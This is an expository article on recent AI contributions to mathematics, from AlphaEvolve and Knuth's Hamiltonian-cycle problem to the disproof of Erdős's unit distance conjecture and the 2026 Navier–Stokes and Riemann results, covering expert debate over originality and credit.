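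Hints often made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. One problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. The score is the square of the set's size, divided by *n*, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 until the team showed it code for a classical construction, after which it reached 2.6390.

Another hint gave AlphaEvolve a target but no method. The task was to find small Nikodym sets, a type of point set, in a finite plane of *q*² points. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out a number of points proportional to *q* log *q*. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible. It improved immediately and eventually found several constructions that left out about that many.

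Something similar happened by accident on another problem, where higher scores were better. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment when two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, published a score of 0.901564, using methods that follow the slope of the score. After seeing their result, the team let AlphaEvolve run for longer. It also found slope-following methods and eventually reached 0.961. In both cases, people supplied evidence that more searching would improve the result.

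Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. They think it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when a result is already within reach, but probably the wrong tool when progress needs a deep new insight. This supports the moderate version of the claim, at least for a 2025 system. But Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have needed months for any one of the results, while the team took a day or two, often working outside its own fields.

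### When a person is the verifier

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need a score that rises with partial success. Proofs can rarely be scored this way, because a single bad step makes a proof wrong. In October 2025 the mathematician Ernest Ryu worked without such a score by checking ChatGPT's proofs himself. According to Quanta Magazine, he asked ChatGPT whether a popular optimisation method, published in 1983, always settles on an answer. ChatGPT kept producing false proofs that contained useful steps, and Ryu put the correct steps into each new prompt. He had a proof for a simplified case after about 12 hours of work over three days, and a full proof a few days later.

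A language model that can run programs can do some of this checking itself.

### Claude's Cycles

The computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working for several weeks on a problem for his book series *The Art of Computer Programming*. In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 solved half of it in about an hour.

The problem concerns *m*³ points, each labelled with three numbers *i*, *j* and *k* from 0 to *m* − 1. Three arrows leave every point, and each raises a different one of the numbers by 1, with *m* − 1 going back to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows among three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had a solution for *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every *m* from 4 to 16. They wanted a rule that works for every *m* above 2.

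Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words and told it to write down the result of each experiment before starting the next. The log lists 31 explorations. Claude first restated the problem as choosing, at each point, which route takes which arrow. Each point allows six choices, so for *m* = 3 there are 6²⁷, or about 10²¹, combinations. Simple formulas failed. The second exploration, a brute-force search of the combinations, was too slow.

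In exploration 15, Claude improved its description of the problem by sorting the points into layers according to *s*, the remainder when *i* + *j* + *k* is divided by *m*. Every arrow leads from one layer to the next. With the layers built in, a search that backs up at dead ends solved *m* = 3 in a tenth of a second, after examining 10,932 partial solutions.

In exploration 20, Claude found a solution for *m* = 4 by simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. But this solved only one size and gave no general rule. Larger annealing runs made no further progress, and after exploration 25 Claude noted that the method could find solutions but not a general construction, adding, "Need pure math." Exploration 27 came very close, with three routes that each visited every point but clashed at a few of them. In exploration 29,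 Claude showed that this whole approach could not work.

In exploration 30, Claude went back to the solution that annealing had found ten explorations earlier. It noticed that within each layer the choice depended on only one of the three numbers. Exploration 31 turned this into a program for general *m*. One of the three routes follows these rules:

- if *s* = 0, raise *i* when *j* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *k*;
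- if *s* = *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* = 0, and otherwise raise *j*;
- in all other layers, raise *k* when *i* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *j*.

Claude checked the program for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and Stappers checked it for every odd *m* up to 101. Stappers had also restarted Claude after errors, which lost some earlier results, and had repeatedly reminded it to keep its log. This help from Stappers was useful, but it included no mathematical ideas.

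Knuth supplied the proof, which also shows why *m* has to be odd. In one stretch of the route above, *k* goes up by 2 between visits to layer 0, and steps of 2 reach every value only if *m* is odd. Knuth also found that the problem has exactly 4,554 solutions for *m* = 3 and that 760 of them extend in the same way to every odd *m*, so about one in six would have served as a starting point. The hard part was discovering what form the rule should take, since ordinary trial and error is enough to find a rule once its form is known.

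For even *m*, Claude solved the cases 4, 6 and 8 but could not generalise. Eventually it could no longer write and run its test programs properly, so Stappers stopped it. Within days, Ho Boon Suan, another of Knuth's friends, used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex to get a program for even *m*. GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof that the program works for every even *m* from 8 upwards, and Ho did not have to edit the proof.

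### The zeros of the zeta function

Claude's hour on Knuth's problem was a small search by the standards of August 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced a result on the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a certain vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven share to at least 67.2%.

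Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had originally asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again. This time Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model with their own tasks. They ran 2,400 shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system), wrote hundreds of programs and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Over the two sessions, Claude produced 31 million tokens.

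Most of this effort did not lead directly to the result. Two subagents developed the main ideas and 13 others contributed to them, while 30 tried to develop ideas and failed. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. The subagents also looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had found it before.

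The result combines two existing lines of work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros that assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had recently shown how to use them without that assumption. Claude combined their results with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000 to build a quadratic form, a mathematical object in which zeros on the line contribute positive parts and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. It then used an inequality that puts a lower limit on the number of independent parts such an object can have, given their sum and the sum of their squares. The simplest inequality of this type applies to ordinary numbers. If some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least 10²/20 = 5 of them are not zero.

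According to Anthropic, the decisive step was treating the positive and negative parts together. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity, and most of the components came from people. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Scientific American, for its article *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. He saw no way to extend these approaches to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved at the time. Even a figure of 100% would not have proved it, because exceptions can make up a negligible share of an infinite total.

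Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper. Claude also worked with another Anthropic employee to write a version of the proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

Sumner left the mathematical choices to Claude. His messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which a simple program could have sent. But Claude had not decided by itself to continue after 650 failures, so someone else had to. Anthropic suggests that Claude doubted its chances because its training had taught it how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, human text supplied the components of the proof but also discouraged Claude from looking for it. Gómez-Serrano likewise found that AlphaEvolve worked better with encouragement, and could not say why.

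### From trials to a new description

The cap set problem has a search space of known size, but the later problems do not. No number of trials could have settled Knuth's question, since there are infinitely many odd values of *m*, and nobody can list all the possible arguments about the zeta function. In both cases Claude needed a description that covered every case at once. It found one after a long run of failures, and in Knuth's problem it did so by examining what a random search had produced. That step fits the definition of insight as a change in how a problem is represented, but it also depended on the search.

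Published cases probably make this kind of search look easier than it is. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI's successes in mathematics are scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures".

A machine can also find an object that people then work out how to describe. In October 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for complicated structures among the possible orderings of a pack of *n* cards. Simple swaps link these orderings into a network, and an interval is the set of orderings that lie between two given ones. Overnight, AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code for building complicated intervals. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when *n* was a power of 2, such as 16. The group studied those intervals and found that they formed enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional equivalents of cubes. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve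 to look for hypercubes, which Geordie Williamson, another of the five, said had been in plain view for 50 years.

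## The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 a language model at OpenAI disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. People had to notice the hypercubes in AlphaEvolve's code themselves, but this model wrote a complete proof. Nine mathematicians then studied the proof and each gave an opinion of it, so this case has the fullest expert discussion of whether a machine's idea was new.

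### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For five points, the maximum is seven. Exact answers soon become too hard to find, so mathematicians study how fast the maximum grows as *n* increases. A row of *n* points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

Erdős saw that a finer grid produces more unit distances. On a grid of whole numbers, a step of *a* across and *b* up has length √(*a*² + *b*²). Shrinking the grid by a factor of √*k*, where *k* is a whole number, turns every step of length √*k* into a step of length one. Each point far from the edge then has one unit-distance neighbour for every way of writing *k* as *a*² + *b*², counting different orders and signs separately. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives the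 examples *k* = 25, where steps such as (5, 0) and (3, 4) provide 12 neighbours, and *k* = 65, which provides 16.

The useful values of *k* are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. If *k* is the product of *t* different primes of this kind, a point has 4 × 2ᵗ neighbours. So 65 = 5 × 13 gives 16, and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. But each new prime is larger than the last, and the steps soon become too long for the grid. On a 16 by 16 grid, *k* = 25 gives 976 pairs and *k* = 65 only 912. With the best choice of *k*, the number of pairs grows like

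*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*),

where *c* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks to zero as *n* grows, though very slowly.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the grid. For any fixed power above 1, such as *n*^1.001, the maximum would fall below that power once *n* was large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, at about *n*^(4/3). Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, and most specialists expected a proof. Nobody had improved on the grid in decades, and in 2023 Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann proved that the conjecture holds for almost every other way of defining distance in the plane.

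### Fixed primes and a growing field

The model's construction is easiest to follow if we first describe Erdős's grid algebraically. We can write the point *a* across and *b* up as *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Among these numbers 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). The two factors are mirror images with the same length, so dividing the first by the second gives a number of length 1. That number is (3 + 4*i*)/5, a unit step 3/5 across and 4/5 up. Every useful prime splits into a mirror pair like this, and choosing one factor from each of *t* pairs gives 2ᵗ combinations.

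These numbers belong to a number field, a system of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Its degree is 2, because two ordinary fractions specify each number in it. In some fields of higher degree, a single ordinary prime splits into many mirror pairs. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one such field and use more and more primes, but the model fixed the primes and let the degree of the field grow without limit.

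OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* sets out the argument, which has four main steps:

1. Take *t* primes and a field of degree 2*f* in which each of them splits into *f* mirror pairs. Choosing one member of every pair gives 2^(*tf*) combinations.
2. Not every combination corresponds to a number in the field. The combinations fall into at most *H*ᶠ classes, for some constant *H*, so one class contains at least 2^(*tf*)/*H*ᶠ of them. Comparing its members with one fixed member produces that many different numbers of length 1.
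3. The points now form a regular grid in a space made of *f* planes, and each of the new steps has length 1 in all *f* planes at once. For a suitable position of the grid, a bounded region contains many pairs of points that are one such step apart.
4. Ignore all the planes except one. The steps still have length 1, and no two points land in the same place.

Let γ = *t* log 2 − log *H*. If γ is positive, a point has on average at least e^(γ*f*/2) neighbours at unit distance. The number of points, *n*, is at most e^(*Bf*) for some constant *B*. The number of pairs is therefore at least

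½ × *n*^(1 + γ/(2*B*)),

which eventually exceeds what the conjecture allows. In Erdős's grid, doubling the number of neighbours requires an ever larger prime. Here it requires only a somewhat higher degree, so the gain does not fade as *n* grows.

The proof needs fields whose degree grows while *H* stays the same and the chosen primes keep splitting. Number theorists already knew how to build them. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that infinite towers of suitable fields exist, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna later developed ways to control how primes split in such towers. The model started each tower with a field built from about ℓ small primes. As ℓ increases, log *H* grows roughly like ℓ log ℓ, while *t* can grow like ℓ², so γ is positive once ℓ is large enough.

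The model proved that the exponent exceeds 1 but did not calculate it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplified the proof and worked through one convenient choice of primes, which gave an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Raising *n*, the number of points, to that power gives twice *n* only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, then chose the fields more carefully and raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). With that exponent, the result is twice *n* at about 3 × 10²¹ points.

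*Erdős unit distance exponent*, a public table of results, lists further improvements that people posted within a week, several of them using ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The highest exponent is about 1.0358. The table also cites Sawin's finding that this general method cannot get beyond about 1.243, so closing the gap to 4/3 would need a different method.

### How the model found it

OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. An AI system wrote the prompt, which OpenAI has published. It contained a definition of the problem, an instruction to find a proof or a disproof, and a statement that partial progress would not count. It did not mention number fields or favour either answer. The model's reply, about three pages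 long, went to an AI grader. OpenAI's researchers examined it only after the grader had reported high confidence that it was correct.

The company has also published that reply word for word, but not the reasoning that preceded it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning. The public version, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, is a summary of more than 100 pages.

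In this version, the model first looks for loopholes in the wording and finds none. It tries adding up *d* unit steps in every possible combination, which gives *n* = 2ᵈ points but only about ½*n* log₂ *n* unit-distance pairs, far fewer than Erdős's grid. It then tries the corners of regular polygons and repeated rotations by the angle of (3 + 4*i*)/5, but neither beats the grid. It also considers several ways of proving the conjecture and judges them too weak.

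The model then notes that the coordinates in a best possible arrangement can always be algebraic numbers, but that their degree might be enormous. It first treats the high degree as an obstacle, but in the next paragraph it suggests that the degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and turns to number fields. It still expresses doubt about the idea, because the harm from the extra dimensions may outweigh the gain from the extra steps.

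Arul Shankar, a number theorist among the nine, reports that most of the model's reasoning went into looking for a counterexample. The model moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Much of the later reasoning consists of checking whether the number of classes could grow too fast, whether two points could coincide in the final plane, and whether the result contradicts known theorems.

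Treating an obstacle as a resource looks like insight, in the sense of a change in how the problem is represented. The summary is weak evidence of how suddenly that change came, because it is a later rewrite of the reasoning and may be tidier than the original. It is better evidence of the type of search. The model considered a varied series of approaches and rejected each for a stated reason, which is much closer to guided search than to brute force.

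vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, offers a sceptical reading. On this view, the model joins fragments of its training data with no grasp of whether the result is true, so the process that produced the proof is the same one that produces invented citations. The proof came out right by luck, and people established afterwards that it was right. The essay adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many wrong proofs the model produced, and concedes that the hardest fact for its reading is that the model generated the whole proof in one go.

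Later tests by OpenAI provide part of the missing number. Understanding AI reports that, with its largest reasoning budget, the model solved the problem in about half of its attempts. The kind of luck vzocca describes would not recur that often. The checks in the summary and the AI grader's verdict also count against the claim that all the judgment came from people. It remains unknown how often the model produced convincing but false proofs of other problems in the collection. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that a single success doesn't show how often AI systems claim proofs that turn out to be wrong.

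### Why people had missed it

According to Alon, probably everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had put it on a list of the ten best only a month before the disproof. Yet Bloom was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid. In Alon and colleagues' paper he explains why people had missed it. A good mathematician would have had to

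- spend serious time on the problem;
- try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had always said it was true;
- believe that other number fields were worth exploring at length;
- know enough about towers of fields to see that existing theory supplied the right ones.

Each condition is unlikely, and a person had to meet all four. If one in ten suitable mathematicians met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Bloom thinks the model met them through wide knowledge of technical methods and superhuman patience with approaches that a person might dismiss.

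Wood thinks attention mattered more than ability. She believes that if someone had assembled experts like these nine a month earlier, asked them for a counterexample, and had them work for as long as they later spent on the model's proof, they would have found one. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, because nobody expected a counterexample. Daniel Litt similarly suggests that specialists had fixed on a wrong belief, or that the solution needed methods from a field most of them did not know. He regards the second possibility as a drawback of specialisation. He also observes that AI systems have done their best independent mathematics by going through whole lists of problems, whereas a person picks a few and tries to understand them deeply.

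Wood's claim is plausible, but nobody can test it now that the answer is public. She also concedes a good deal to the model, because her experts would have been told to look for a counterexample, whereas the model had to make that choice itself.

Two of the nine explain why even someone looking in the right area could have given up. Sawin had worked out that fixing a field and adding primes gives Erdős's old bound again, whichever field one chooses, so the calculation gives no sign that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of fields, all with degrees below a fixed limit, and made no progress. He thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. Someone attempting it has to decide how large the primes and the region should be and how completely the primes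 should split, with little intuition about how these choices interact. Tsimerman thinks AI may have an advantage in such work because it can continue for longer without being overwhelmed.

### How original the idea was

Shankar gives the model the most credit. He calls the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them through. He says the model made two changes to Erdős's approach. The first, fixing the primes and varying the field, is familiar in some parts of number theory. The second, varying the field up a tower of growing degree, is much less common, especially for a problem in a space of fixed dimension.

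Other experts point to precedents. Alon and colleagues list earlier uses of field towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high-dimensional space. Those problems are already high-dimensional, so fields of high degree are a more obvious tool for them than for points in a plane. Sorting combinations into classes resembles an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007 for a different purpose. Understanding AI concludes that the model applied existing ideas cleverly but introduced no new technique.

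Victor Wang and Wood discuss how much the model's answer draws on these authors' work. The original answer names Golod and Shafarevich, but not Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, or Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Wood notes that when a person leaves out closely related work, readers assume the person didn't know about it and had the idea independently, but they can't assume this of a model that has in some sense read everything. Wang thinks the model probably did use the papers by Hajir and his co-authors, and asks whether mathematicians who publish freely have agreed to let companies profit from their work in this way.

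This evidence supports calling the proof a recombination, or combinational creativity in Boden's terms. It gives little support to the strong version of the claim, because people supplied the parts but no new idea for joining them, and the result contradicted what most of the experts believed.

Bloom judges an AI proof by whether it teaches mathematicians anything. He gave a qualified yes for this one, because it showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than anyone had suspected. He thought some geometers would be disappointed that it brought no new geometric tools.

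A week after the announcement, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, used fields of growing degree to disprove another famous conjecture, which concerns the sums and products of pairs of numbers in a set. The set 1 to 10 has 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the first ten powers of 2 have 19 products but 55 sums. The conjecture stated that in any large set of *m* numbers, at least one of the two counts is close to *m*². Bloom and colleagues built sets of real numbers in which both counts stay below *m*^(2−*c*), for a fixed *c* above zero. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) accepts their statement that people did most of this work, and remarks that here too the ingredients already existed but the right combination was hard to find.

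### A suggestion from inside OpenAI

Some critics suspect that the model got the key idea from a person. Tsimerman says he tried number fields at the suggestion of Boris Alexeev, a mathematician with ties to OpenAI. If someone close to the company already had the idea, the claim that the model worked alone would look doubtful.

But Tsimerman reports that Alexeev suggested using fields of *bounded* degree, and the disproof depends on letting the degree grow. Tsimerman thought of letting it grow but gave the idea up. The overlap is therefore the decision to look for a counterexample in a family of number fields. That decision is a real part of the solution and corresponds to two of Bloom's four conditions, but it is not the decisive step. Even that decision does not appear in the published prompt.

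Someone could also have steered the model without typing a hint, by stopping unpromising attempts and restarting from better ones. The final text would look the same and the raw reasoning is private, so only OpenAI's statement that the process was fully automatic rules this out. The later success rate of about one in two makes it less likely that the model needed such help. Some outside evidence comes from Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, who found soon after the announcement that GPT-5.5, a model already available to the public, could disprove the conjecture when given a small hint.

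### Measuring difficulty by the length of the hints

Ma's experiment resembles a measure of difficulty that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers proposes in Alon and colleagues' paper. Gowers first misheard the news, thought the model had *proved* the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because a proof would have seemed to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He stresses that he is not saying this is what happened. He proposes the measure to try to work out whether his relief was justified.

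The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gowers's measure, which he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", starts from the shortest string of bits that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct a proof. He imagines a hint book in which the more common and general a hint is, the shorter its code. What experts already know, or can easily look up, adds little or nothing to the string's length.

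This first definition has two defects, and Gowers suggests a repair for each. Experts could do without a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2ᵏ possible strings, so he replaces *k* with something like

2ᵏ + *t*,

where *t* is the time needed to reconstruct the proof once the hints are known. Ten bits of hints are worth about a thousand trials and forty bits about a trillion, so patience can replace a short string of hints but not a long one. He adds that a fuller version would count the time spent exploring each possible string.

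The other defect is that a short hint may be very surprising. An expert who gives the conjecture a 5% chance of being false learns about 4.3 bits from the hint "Look for a counterexample", because log₂ 20 is about 4.3. That is more than the one bit the hint seems to be worth as a choice between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. Gowers counts himself among those the hint would have surprised. He had thought a little about the problem but had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

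For the unit distance problem, he suggests this sequence of hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best construction known. An expert would rewrite Erdős's grid in terms of numbers *a* + *bi* and then try other number fields.
3. Use a sequence of fields with increasing degree, but keep the primes below a fixed size.

The third hint came from Sawin, who thought it would help a great deal but probably would not reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise. Gowers still estimates that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short. He compares it with the proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz that *n* points must determine nearly *n* different distances, a question from the same 1946 paper by Erdős. That proof used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem, and he suspects its hints would be quite a bit longer. If so, the model did not match the best human work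 on a neighbouring problem. It had an advantage on one type of problem, where the hints are short and wide knowledge and a willingness to pursue unlikely statements are enough.

The proposal clarifies what the nine disagree about. Wood thinks it would have been enough to assemble the right experts, which would in effect have given them the first hint as well as the right colleagues. Tsimerman's list of choices suggests that the remaining steps needed more bits of guidance than Gowers allows. The measure also fits search well, because it counts how much guidance a searcher needs before patient searching is enough to find the rest.

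It is not yet a usable measurement. Gowers gives no total in bits, unlike later work that measures how well a model predicts published research ideas. The answer also depends on which experts receive the hints, and people who know the proof have to write them. Hindsight makes proofs look shorter, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished argument obvious. By July, Terence Tao had written *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, in which he looks for proofs of the result that use as little algebraic number theory as possible. Making a proof easier to follow in this way doesn't show that it was easy to find.

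### Gowers's prediction

Gowers did not expect the comforting conclusion to last. He wrote that it would last only if AI were for some fundamental reason much worse than people at exploring the space of hints, and he saw no obvious sign of this in the model's reasoning. He bet that progress was not about to level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not dismiss afterwards as easier than they had thought. Even if progress did stop, he added, people would struggle to compete, because they also have great difficulty finding proofs that need long hints.

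The first part of the bet looked sound within six months. In October, OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community certified the proof as correct. The Riemann proof is the kind of result Gowers had been relieved not to see in May, because it proves a famous statement true and so cannot be a lucky counterexample. Whether it would also need long hints is a separate question.

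In a footnote, Gowers also guessed that AI would soon be good at building theories, framing definitions and asking interesting questions. These abilities are harder to test than the ability to solve a problem. Erdős had already asked the unit distance question, and its two possible answers were clear before the model began.

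## Navier–Stokes, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled three questions far more famous than the unit distance problem. All three proofs passed Lean's checks, but they differ in how much of the idea came from people.

| | Navier–Stokes (September) | Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
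| Question | Can a smoothly moving fluid reach infinite speed? | Does the logic problem 3-SAT need exponential time? | Do the zeta function's important zeros all lie on one line? |
| Answer | Yes, under a suitable outside force | No | Yes |
| Source of the approach | Published work by two mathematicians | An AI model, by Anthropic's account | An Anthropic mathematician, then Claude |

### The forcing approach to Navier–Stokes

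The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν Δ*u* + *f*.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid with velocity *u*. The right side adds up the effects of pressure (*p*), internal friction (with strength ν) and any outside force (*f*). A second equation expresses the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. If ν is zero, these become the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid.

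Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most specialists leave the external force out of the Navier–Stokes equations because they assume it makes no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw it as a way to make the equations break down. The official problem allows anyone trying to prove a breakdown to choose any smooth force that fades away at large distances and times. But a bounded force acting for a limited time cannot by itself push anything to infinite speed, so the breakdown must also depend on the fluid's own motion.

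Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis, written when most others in the field relied on computer simulation. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow under a smooth force. Roughly, each layer is finer than the last, and the earlier layers strengthen the later ones, so their combination blows up.

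The combined force was the weak point, because infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose each layer's force is a wave three times as fine as the previous one and half as high. The heights add up to no more than twice the first, but each wave is one and a half times as steep as the one before. After 20 more layers the waves are over 3,000 times as steep as the first, and the infinite sum has no definite slope anywhere. If the wave in layer *k* instead had height 3^(−*k*²), the sum would be smooth. The difficulty was making each layer's force shrink that fast while the flow still blew up.

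Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did not get that far. The force in their Euler result has first derivatives but need not have second ones, according to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026). With Fan Zheng, they extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction. Full friction is harder to overcome because it damps the finest layers most, so that a wave with a third of the wavelength dies away nine times as fast.

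### Two teams with AI

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in a personal capacity, spent about a year trying to make the force smooth, with help from several AI models. By 15 August they had a proof for the Euler equations, and a week later they had a version verified in Lean. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read".

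*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a related paper on fluid in a porous material, describes who did what. Its authors supplied the ideas for adapting the older argument to a smooth force. Claude identified the key elements of that argument and reproduced it. Claude and OpenAI's Codex then wrote the main text, kept track of the constants and translated the proof into Lean. Claude's first version stayed closer to the original proof and was overcomplicated.

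OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used groups of agents, which were copies of an unreleased model that worked autonomously and exchanged messages. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle the Euler problem. About 10,000 then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and found a blow-up under a smooth force. Another model needed 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean. The agents sent almost five million messages, or about 500 each. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Smithsonian Magazine (2026) describes the flow they found as a vortex that spirals inward and is stretched like spaghetti.

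Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Their unusual approach already existed, and the machines overcame the last obstacle in days. This fits the moderate version of the claim. OpenAI's Euler result fits it less well, because that proof uses no outside force, and Bubeck says the model used a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

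### Buckmaster's complaint and OpenAI's answer

Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their results at 11:58 p.m. on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof the next day. In an accompanying statement, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress, then concentrated on forcing and used its model to finish the proof. He and Alpöge had been using Codex and thought their prompts were private. By his account, Bubeck told him that the model had not seen those prompts but would not say whether it had been trained on user data. Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a Navier–Stokes paper and wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

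Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he denies that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work influenced OpenAI and says, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". He accepts that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to theirs. OpenAI credits them with proving the three-dimensional Euler result first, but claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

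Outsiders cannot settle whether private prompts played a part without OpenAI's records, but both sides agree that rumours came first, which matters more here. OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that its attempt was inspired by reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The reports were wrong, since the pair had only an unverified proof of an easier version of Navier–Stokes. But even a false rumour can convince a team that a problem is worth millions of dollars of computing, much as AlphaEvolve improved once people had told it what result was possible. If the rumour also mentioned forcing, it would have been much more useful.

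### Where Navier–Stokes stands

OpenAI has released Lean proofs of the blow-up in both unlimited and periodic space, and of the Euler result, according to *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians have been slower to check the proof by reading it. In late November, NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) reported that mathematicians thought the proof looked right but had not yet fully examined it. Some are already working with it, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) cites particular sections of OpenAI's 166-page manuscript.

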